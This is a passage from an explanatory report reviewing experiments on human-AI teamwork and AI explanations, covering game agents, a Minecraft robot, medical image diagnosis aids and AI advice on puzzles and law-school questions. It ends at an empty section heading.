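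Team scores were again only weakly correlated with participants' teamwork ratings (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the clicks that followed a played card concerned a card already known to be unplayable, although such plays were rare. Siu and colleagues also estimate that the teamwork rating falls by 26% for each percentage point increase in the rate of discarding playable cards. This estimate is less reliable, because apart from the random agent, no agent they compared made this mistake in more than about half a per cent of its moves.

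They recommend training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining such moves to people before play starts. The first option rules out good moves that look like mistakes.

### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tried a different remedy, giving the machine a better idea of its partner. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. They designed five kitchens, each requiring a different kind of coordination. In one, the cooks must get past each other in a narrow ring, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone.

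The researchers first recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this imitator as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of varied agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents.

The agent trained on human play earned significantly more points overall than the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some kitchens, people paired with it scored more than pairs of people did.

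In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to move in one direction and collided with their human partners until the person gave way. The agent trained on human play usually let the person choose the route when it was carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when it was fetching soup. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other.

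No agent explained anything in this experiment, yet people learned to predict even the self-play agents. In the smallest kitchen, these agents always took the same path to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. Carroll and colleagues think this is partly why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones, which could not adapt. Participants formed a usable mental model just by watching, which is consistent with the weak reading of the claim. Carroll and colleagues measured points but not trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants also came to trust their partners.

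The remedy depends on how accurately the imitator models people. In the two kitchens where it predicted people poorly, the advantage largely disappeared. A related program, which planned its moves around an inaccurate model of its simulated partner, got stuck in loops. The imitator may have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the population-trained agent also had varied partners and still did poorly, but they do not rule it out.

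Later researchers trained agents with a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi to cope with many conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 users played with four agents, and only with CoMeDi did they beat the average score they could expect with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). Even a varied set of training partners can lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose varied partners all aimed for the best score by cooking onion soup. When a person chose to cook tomato soup, the agent added onions and spoiled the order.

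### Explanations on a building site

In the card and cooking games, people had to understand their partners from behaviour alone. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, added explanations during the work. In the video game *Minecraft*, a person and a robot had to put up a four-level house of 89 pieces as fast as possible. The robot gathered materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the person could build. The person could always see what the robot saw but could not send it messages.

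Two small decision trees controlled the robot. The first inferred what the person was doing, and the second used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The robot came in three versions.

- One gave no explanation.
- One showed a short status phrase with the outcome of the trees.
- One showed the decision trees themselves, with the path currently in use highlighted.

The trees shown on the screen also controlled the robot, so they were necessarily an accurate explanation of its behavior. Few real systems are simple enough to be explained this way.

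A first experiment measured *situation awareness*, or how well people know what is going on around them. Forty-eight participants watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions about what was happening now, how the robot was making its decisions, and what it would do next. Explanations made no difference to answers about what was happening now, because the view from the robot's camera was enough. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees improved their predictions of its next action.

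In the second experiment, 30 people who already knew *Minecraft* built the house once alone and then three times with the robot. Paleja and colleagues clustered them by their solo building times into 13 novices and 17 experts.

| | Status phrase | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the robot's decisions (observers) | Better | Better |
| Predicting its next action (observers) | No significant gain | Better |
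| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant gain |
| Experts' building time | Slower with explanations (both forms pooled) | Slower with explanations (both forms pooled) |

The explanation that best helped observers predict the robot did not help anyone build faster. Experts were even slower when the screen showed both trees than when it showed only the one that chose the robot's actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved as experts expected, so reading the explanation took time and taught them little they could use. The contrast between novices and experts is provisional because the groups were small and the split was based on the data rather than planned in the original design.

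People nonetheless liked the robot better when it showed its trees. They rated it as more intelligent, and participants who saw only the tree for its actions also trusted it more than the version that explained nothing. The robot behaved the same way throughout, so experts had no reason based on speed to prefer the version that explained itself. The experiment did not test whether people relied on the robot more wisely, since building time does not show whether they noticed when it was doing the wrong thing.

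### Trust in a rescue robot

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, looks at how much the two partners depend on each other. In one experiment, 72 participants each had ten minutes to work with a simulated robot to find eight injured victims among 28 figures spread over nine areas and bring them to safety in a fixed order. Each participant worked with one of four kinds of robot. The silent robot gave no information, the transparent one reported what it was doing, and the explainable one also gave its reasons. The adaptive one adjusted its messages to time pressure and relevance.

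Everyone did the task twice. In one version, the person and the robot each had four victims of their own and could work almost independently. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell a boy from a girl, so the person had to help.

People trusted robots that communicated more than silent ones and understood them more easily, and Verhagen found no evidence that the messages increased workload. Explanations also led people to rely on the robot more, which is an improvement only if the robot was right when they followed it. When the partners depended heavily on each other, only the explainable robot gave people better situation awareness than the silent one.

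Dependence itself had a large effect. When the partners had to work closely together, workload and situation awareness rose, while trust, reliance and team performance fell. Situation awareness was also more strongly linked to good performance than when the partners worked separately. People who needed the robot's help, and had to make up for what it could not do, seem to have paid closer attention to it.

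Lower trust may have been more accurate here. Another experiment in the dissertation examined trust calibration directly and found early signs that acting jointly with a machine helps people match their trust to its abilities. If this holds, people could calibrate their trust without depending on explanations. The finding also suggests that how much people trust a robot in a task where they barely need it may poorly predict how they will treat it when they do need it.

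### What an explanation costs

Reading a robot's messages takes time and attention away from the work. Suppose a message takes three seconds to read, and one message in ten prevents a mix-up that would have wasted twenty seconds. Reading each message then saves only two seconds on average, less than the time it takes. In general, a message is worth reading during the work if *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that it prevents a mix-up, *L* is the time the mix-up would waste and *c* is the time it takes to read. For experts who already guess the robot's next move correctly, *q* is close to zero, so even a perfectly faithful explanation slows them down. Novices have more to gain, but a decision tree may take too long to read.

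This helps explain why Verhagen found no extra workload while the *Minecraft* experts lost time. Short messages have a low *c*, and people who depend on a robot with unfamiliar limits have a high *q*. The experiments also measured different things, and people can lose a few seconds to a display without finding the task harder. Time pressure makes the calculation less favourable. Verhagen cites research in which people in a hurry process information less thoroughly and more selectively, so the adaptive robot was designed to say less when time was short.

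One way to lower *c* is to show the machine's predicted actions without the reasons for them. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an *Overcooked* display that draws the machine's likely next moves as arrows and icons in the kitchen. A player can read an arrow at a glance, but the arrow is only a forecast, and a player who steps aside for a wrong one may be worse off than one who watched the machine.

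Explanations can also be given before or after the task, when reading and talking don't interrupt it. Siu and colleagues note that human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review it together afterwards. People who played with the AI agent Other-Play could do neither, and had three games to learn how their unfamiliar partner played.

Agents of this kind are still used as test partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) drew on a Hanabi study in which 94 people played with a person, a learned agent and Piers, a rule-based agent from 2017. The Hanabi and *Overcooked* agents and the *Minecraft* robot could not hold a conversation. A teammate built on a language model could answer questions whenever the person chose to ask, so people would spend time on an explanation only when they expected it to be worthwhile. The answer would be quick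 to get, but unlike the robot's decision trees, it would not be guaranteed by design to reflect how the teammate made its decisions.

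## Diagnosis from medical images with human-like explanations

The *Minecraft* robot could show people exactly how it chose its actions because two small decision trees controlled it. A neural network that reads medical images has millions of numerical weights, which can't be shown as a simple diagram. One alternative is for the network to give reasons in the terms a specialist would use, so that a doctor can check each one against the image.

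Melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, is a good test of this approach. Dermatologists examine a suspicious spot under magnification and look for features that distinguish a melanoma from a nevus, or ordinary mole. Neural networks can also tell the two apart, but they may rely on anything in their training images that correlates with the diagnosis, such as a ruler or the marks surgeons draw on skin.

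### Training a network on dermatologists' reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that must find the warning signs dermatologists look for before it can diagnose melanoma. They first listed the features that support each diagnosis. Those for melanoma include thick branched lines, grey patterns and black dots near the edge of the lesion, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then examined 3,611 images of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy, selected the features that supported each diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

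The network was a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition design from 2015. It was trained to predict the features by minimising the error *F* + 10*R*. *F* measures how often it got the features wrong. *R* measures the mismatch between the regions that most influenced its predictions and the regions the dermatologists had outlined. The system then uses a fixed rule to diagnose melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma features, and nevus otherwise.

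On test images, the system's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and of nevi diagnosed correctly) was 81%, compared with 80% for the same network trained on diagnoses alone. Chanda and colleagues conclude that there need be no trade-off between performance and interpretability. The evidence for such a broad conclusion is limited, since with about 200 test lesions each figure is uncertain by five or six percentage points, but using the human vocabulary did not visibly reduce accuracy here.

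### What the reasons changed

The researchers then had 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnose the same small set of lesions three times. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and its reasons in the third. The reasons were the names of the features, outlines showing where they were, and a note on whether the evidence for them was strong. At least two weeks passed between phases, and nobody told the clinicians that the lesions were the same.

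| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the system's diagnosis alone made clinicians clearly more accurate, but adding reasons made no significant further difference (*p* = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the system more often when it gave reasons, and some of the extra agreement seems to have been with its mistakes. There were only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting a wrong one meant choosing the right one. Clinicians corrected 37% of the system's errors without reasons and 32% with them, a drop that was not significant (*p* = 0.126) and may be due to chance. There is no sign that reasons helped clinicians catch errors.

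Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose significantly, by an average of 12%, as did their trust in the system's, by 18%. On the ten-point scales the clinicians used, average trust rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The percentages are larger, probably because they average the relative change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%. The phase with reasons always came last, so some of the increase may also reflect growing familiarity with the system or the task.

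Some extra trust was justified, because the system was far more accurate than the clinicians alone, and they would have done better on these images by always following it. But calibrated trust should also fall when the system's confidence is lower, and the clinicians' trust did not. It averaged 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not.

### Trust and shared reasons

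In the first phase, the clinicians had chosen features from the same list to justify their own diagnoses, so Chanda and colleagues could test whether they trusted the system more when its reasons matched their own. The researchers measured the match on a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical features), and looked only at cases where clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis.

When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust rose somewhat with the match between their reasons (a correlation of 0.23). Across all the cases where they agreed on the diagnosis, this relationship was absent in the second phase, when clinicians could not see the system's reasons. The relationship therefore did not arise just because some lesions are easy to diagnose and explain. When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). The system's most common reason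 for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that resembles a melanoma. It had learned this reason largely from one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images. That dermatologist had used the term for most nevi, and many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with it.

Dermatologists also differ considerably in their reasons. Two clinicians' reasons for the same image had an average match of 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the system. The system's reasons are therefore about as close to a dermatologist's as another dermatologist's are, but that is a low standard. A match is also weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, because the clinician and the system may make the same mistakes, as Maia and a human partner may.

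In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the diagnosis from an updated system and then with its reasons as well. This time the reasons raised balanced accuracy significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. The researchers suggest several causes, including a more accurate system and a simpler display that showed only the reason in which the system was most confident. The order of the phases was again fixed, so practice could account for part of the gain.

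They also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. The dermatologists looked at more points in an image when they disagreed with the system, whether or not it provided explanations. This suggests that they examine an image more closely when they disagree, but that does not protect against a wrong diagnosis they find plausible.

### A biased system and its heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a system is systematically wrong, which neither melanoma study set out to do. The randomised experiment involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, along with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease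 was the cause.

After two cases without advice, everyone received six with it, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map. Applying the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| From the sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
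| From the biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice did far more harm than the sound advice did good. The heat map recovered about two of the eleven points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), but this could easily be chance. The map may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to have undone most of the damage.

A heat map colours an image according to how strongly each area influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common way of making one, uses many coarse grids of numbers from a late layer of the network. Each grid records where in the image a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the grid's values rose, then adds the weighted grids together. The resulting map shows where the influential patterns are, but not what they are or why they count towards the diagnosis.

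In one of the biased models, the bias was visible on the map. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained this model to predict a patient's age but presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. On one X-ray, the map highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

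To benefit from the map, they had to know that the colours marked influence on the output, notice that the coloured areas had nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the model was unsound. They could easily have thought that the map was merely imprecise. This error was at least visible on the map, but a map can also highlight the right area when the model is using it for the wrong reason. Chanda and colleagues describe how a dermatologist who finds a genuine warning sign inside a highlighted region will assume that the system used it, but cannot know whether it did.

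### Boxes and typical examples

A heat map is a *local* explanation, one about the particular image the doctor is examining. A *global* explanation describes how the system works in general. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publicised a 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues that compared the two kinds. The local explanation was a box on the chest X-ray marking the area that supported the diagnosis. For the global explanation, physicians saw a typical X-ray of the same disease and read that the system had found the two images similar.

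The experiment involved 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each saw eight cases with one kind of explanation, and the advice was usually wrong in two of them.

| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | About 19 seconds | About 23 seconds |

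In this report's terms, the first row is agreement with correct advice and the second is error recovery. Boxes clearly improved agreement with correct advice. The difference in error recovery was not significant, though there were few cases with wrong advice to measure it on. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice, which they treated as a sign of reliance without checking. With boxes, physicians agreed faster with both right and wrong advice. They rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful and were equally confident with both, so they do not seem to have noticed the effect on their behaviour.

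If these figures hold, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall unless the system is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, so quicker agreement with the system helps on average. But the average doesn't show which patients are misdiagnosed. If a system overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, a doctor who quickly agrees with it will keep making the same mistake with that group.

Some experiments cannot show whether physicians miss errors in AI advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), marks on the image helped physicians who were not radiologists, but all the advice was correct.

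Explanations do not always raise trust. A 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, covers seven studies of medical imaging, of which four found higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), a system that listed how much each feature contributed improved clinicians’ accuracy, but they reported trusting it less than an established clinical score.

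### Human terms and human workings

A machine can explain its output in human terms even if it did not produce that output the way a human would. The studies above differ in how closely the explanation is tied to the process that produced the output.

| Explanation | In a specialist's terms? | Link to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma features (2024) | Yes | A fixed rule derives the diagnosis from the features |
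| Melanoma features (2025) | Yes | The same network predicts features and diagnosis separately |
| Heat map on a chest X-ray | Only a location | Calculated from the network |
| Box or typical example on a chest X-ray | Yes | None, because radiologists wrote the advice and made the explanations |

The 2024 melanoma system comes closest to cognitive congruence. Its last step resembles a checklist that dermatologists use, and it would not diagnose melanoma without finding the features it lists. To that extent, its explanation is faithful by design, like the *Minecraft* robot's. But the list does not explain how the network found a "grey pattern" in the pixels, which it may have done quite differently from a dermatologist.

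The outlines are less certain than the names. Training rewarded the network when its influential regions matched the dermatologists' drawings, which could in principle improve its outlines more than the reasoning behind them. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the regions that the map marked as important and measured how much the output changed. This tests whether the regions mattered to the system, regardless of what a dermatologist would think of them.

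The 2025 system loosened the link between features and diagnosis. Few images come with dermatologists' notes, so the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without notes. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on images from the same sources (86.5% against 83.6%) and about as accurate on images from a separate clinic. The two outputs are related because they draw on the same network, but the design doesn't prevent the system from diagnosing melanoma for one reason and displaying another. The dermatologists would have seen much the same kind of explanation either way. This problem is more serious in language models that write out their reasoning.

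The chest X-ray experiments show that an unfaithful explanation can increase trust, while a faithful one may barely affect it. The boxes had no model behind them, so they could not be faithful, yet they sped up agreement. The heat map of the age model reflected what the model was using but hardly helped.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that restricting their system to human terms gives up the chance to find patterns dermatologists have not noticed. AlphaZero seems to have taught the grandmasters something new, but a system restricted in this way could not do the same for its users.

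### The case for explanations in the clinic

The strongest argument for explanations is their usefulness to the people who build and test these systems. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the lesion and the surrounding skin, where rulers and surgical marks usually are, influenced each network. Average influence was about 36 times higher inside the lesion than outside for their system, but only about 4 times higher for the ordinary network. The two were almost equally accurate, so testing accuracy on the same images would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, a developer who saw bones highlighted across hundreds of X-rays would have good reason to suspect the pneumonia model. Developers have time to look for such patterns across many images, whereas a doctor sees one image at a time and has a patient waiting.

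A second argument for explainability is that the clinician is responsible for the diagnosis and may have to justify it to the patient. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) describes explainability as required by European transparency standards and wanted by both physicians and patients. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Chanda and colleagues cite critics who would rather rely on thorough testing, because explanations can mislead. Chanda and colleagues want testing too, but think that doctors also need a way to judge individual cases.

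Explanations that name features can be useful even when they don't reflect how the network reached its diagnosis, because a dermatologist can check them against the patient's skin. If the explanation is "grey patterns at this spot" and she sees them there, she can give them to the patient as her own reason for removing the lesion. This makes her decision accountable, but she still won't know when the network will fail.

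Some explanations seem to expose errors. In interviews for a 2026 study of cancer staging from body scans, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, users said they most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, though these took more effort to use. Another kind of explanation let users verify individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it revealed mistakes. These self-reports do not establish that anyone made better decisions, but calibrated trust does require confidence to fall after a visible error.

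Another option is to tell people about a system's weaknesses in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 members of the British public judge 15 outputs from a skin-lesion classifier, each with a heat map and a score for how reliable the prediction was. The classifier, an EfficientNet-V2-S, is a newer design than ResNet50 but still only sorts images. None of the experiments described here used a conversational model that a doctor could question about an image. The researchers varied what people learned about the system beforehand. Only one introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions tracked the system's performance: a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output.

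Judging more cases did not steadily improve the participants' calibration. They never found out which lesions were melanomas, so they had little to learn from. Dermatologists get a laboratory result for the lesions they remove, but usually not for those they leave in place after a machine has classified them as harmless.

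## Machine advice on puzzles and exam questions

Puzzles and exam questions have known answers, unlike skin lesions that are never removed, so researchers can count how often people accept good advice and how often they correct bad advice. They can also set the AI's error rate in advance. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments to test what an explanation adds to an AI's answer. The paradox is that a fluent explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

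### Advice first, explanation second

In the smallest experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles from a set called RAVEN. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and the participant has to work out the pattern and choose the missing picture from eight options. Participants first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation.

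Everyone saw two kinds of explanation: a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a heat map for a neural network built to solve these puzzles. To make the map, the researchers blacked out one small patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's score for its answer changed.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
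| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation that followed raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation, so on average it didn't make them better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes. With only 27 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

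When the AI disagreed with them, the participants least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while the most confident switched 36% of the time. This is sensible if people know when they are right, but their confidence doesn't show whether the AI is right. Participants also had little information about the AI's accuracy. The researchers told them that it was right about 76% of the time, a figure that combined the puzzle network (88% on a standard test) and Claude (10 of the 16 puzzles).

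### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In the two larger experiments, each participant received only one kind of support. A hundred people solved visual puzzles, and 80 answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions. The researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Anyone who always followed it would therefore score 60%.

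| Task and support | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation written by the AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
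| Law questions, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people without help scored 24.6%, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and people who also saw a heat map scored 55.0%. Most of the improvement came with the answer.

Cohen and colleagues emphasize that people recovered from fewer errors with written explanations than with probabilities. Each group faced 80 wrong answers, of which the explanation group corrected 13 and the probability group 30. Recovery varied significantly across all the kinds of support taken together (*p* < .001), but that test does not show that these two groups differ from each other, and with 20 people in each, the estimates are rough. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless claim in the abstract that explanations substantially suppress recovery from errors.

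The comparison also calls for caution because the two groups solved different puzzles and got advice from different AIs. One group got explanations from Claude, and the other got probabilities from the puzzle network. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot. The probabilities also showed people which option the network ranked second, which gave them a good alternative when that option was correct.

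In each experiment, the paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery. Two different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least one in each pair is probably a mistake. The statistic for the puzzles implies six groups, although only five took part. The sixth seems to be *selective automation*, a policy that Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards from the probability group's answers.

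Selective automation accepts the AI's answer when the probability of its first choice exceeds that of its second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Its projected score of 69.5% was the best result on the puzzles, but nobody worked under this policy. The policy doesn't require the AI to explain its answers or the person to judge the AI.

On the law questions, people who read the AI's written explanations adopted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, and they were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (*p* < .001). However, no group answered the law questions without help, so the experiment cannot show whether people did better with the AI than they would have alone.

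Showing people probabilities helped them little here. For the puzzles, the probabilities came from the network's output scores, which were often spread over several options and were lower when the network was more likely to be wrong. For the law questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each option. It usually gave very high confidence whether it was right or wrong, so people could not tell from the numbers when to be careful.

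Claude's explanations gave the logic behind its chosen picture, while ChatGPT-5's gave a sentence or two on every option, including the ones it rejected, so readers could compare them. Recovering from wrong advice was also easier on the law questions because they had only four options. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and guesses among the rest has a one in three chance of being right on a law question, but only one in seven on a puzzle.

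Cohen and colleagues conclude that trust, confidence and perceived clarity are poor guides to performance. The staged experiment supports this for confidence. In the larger experiments, though, the kind of support that people rated highest for trust and clarity was also the one that made them most accurate: probabilities for the puzzles, and the AI's written explanations for the law questions. (The differences in trust were not significant.)

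### When a team beats its AI

The accuracy figures in the table follow from the other two columns. As before, *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* the agreement with correct advice and *r* the error recovery, so the team's accuracy is:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

For people who read the AI's explanations of the law questions, this gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, or 72.5%.

A person working with an AI outscores the AI alone if they correct more of its answers than they make wrong. This happens when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*), where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *a* is the share of its right answers that the person keeps. On the law questions, people with written explanations corrected 19.0% of all answers and made 6.5% wrong, so they scored 12.5 percentage points above the AI. On the puzzles,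 people with written explanations corrected 6.5% and made 9.5% wrong, so they scored 3 points below it.

The formula also shows where a gain came from. Written explanations raised accuracy on the law questions by 24 points compared with showing only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and 8 from people correcting more of its wrong ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from reducing underreliance among people who had been rejecting more than a third of the AI's correct answers.

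Solving the inequality for *p* gives the AI accuracy below which a team with a given *a* and *r* comes out ahead:

*p* < *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

For the law questions with written explanations, the limit is about 81%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 87%, well below the AI alone. In practice, people might challenge a better AI less often, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

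In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often confusing how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow advice and how well they tell good advice from bad. This distinction is useful for the puzzles, where people with written explanations adopted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and up to 83.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure is an upper limit because some people may have replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer. These people followed the AI often, but there is little sign that they could tell when it was right.

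### What happens across many experiments

Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which used law-school questions as well as book and beer reviews. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) cites that experiment as evidence that explanations can make people follow wrong suggestions more readily. Cohen and colleagues' law-school result is more favourable, but mainly for the AI's own explanations, since people given the expert explanations still scored lower than the AI.

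Reviews that pool many experiments give steadier estimates than single experiments, provided that they compare the same things. If a review compares people who get advice and an explanation with people who get no help, any difference includes the value of the advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a review has to compare them with people who get the same advice without one. Some reviews use a harder standard, which is whether the person and the AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone.

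The reviews report differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 15 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 is 7.5 points and a difference of 0.1 is 1.5 points.

| Review | What it compares | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Advice with explanation against no help | 0.59 |
| | Advice with explanation against bare advice | 0.07 (not significant) |
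| Haag (2026) | Advice with explanation against no help | 0.52 |
| | Advice with explanation against bare advice | 0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 |
| | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most direct test of what explanations add. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles and compares explained advice with no help (4,589 participants) and with bare advice (7,706 participants). A smaller version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), used 14 papers and found the same difference of 0.09 between explained and bare advice, though it was not yet significant. The added studies made the estimate more precise.

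Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for weaknesses such as poorly documented random assignment, and found that explanations seemed to help more in the weaker studies. The difference was 0.05 in the soundest studies and 0.28 in the least sound. Without the least sound studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The type of explanation had no clear effect.

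Haag's review excludes studies in which people saw the explanation only after finishing a task, and studies that asked people to predict the AI's output. It therefore cannot show whether explanations improve people's mental models, which they might use on later tasks.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at human–AI teams in general. On average, the teams did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Which member was better at the task mattered more. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (a difference of 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

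Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the formula, since someone who can answer a question without help is better able to correct a wrong answer.

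Their follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 mostly newer papers. It again finds that people working with AI do better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (−0.35). This time, working with AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Perhaps written explanations from language models are more useful than older kinds. But the finding comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AIs or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

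### Learning whether the advice was right

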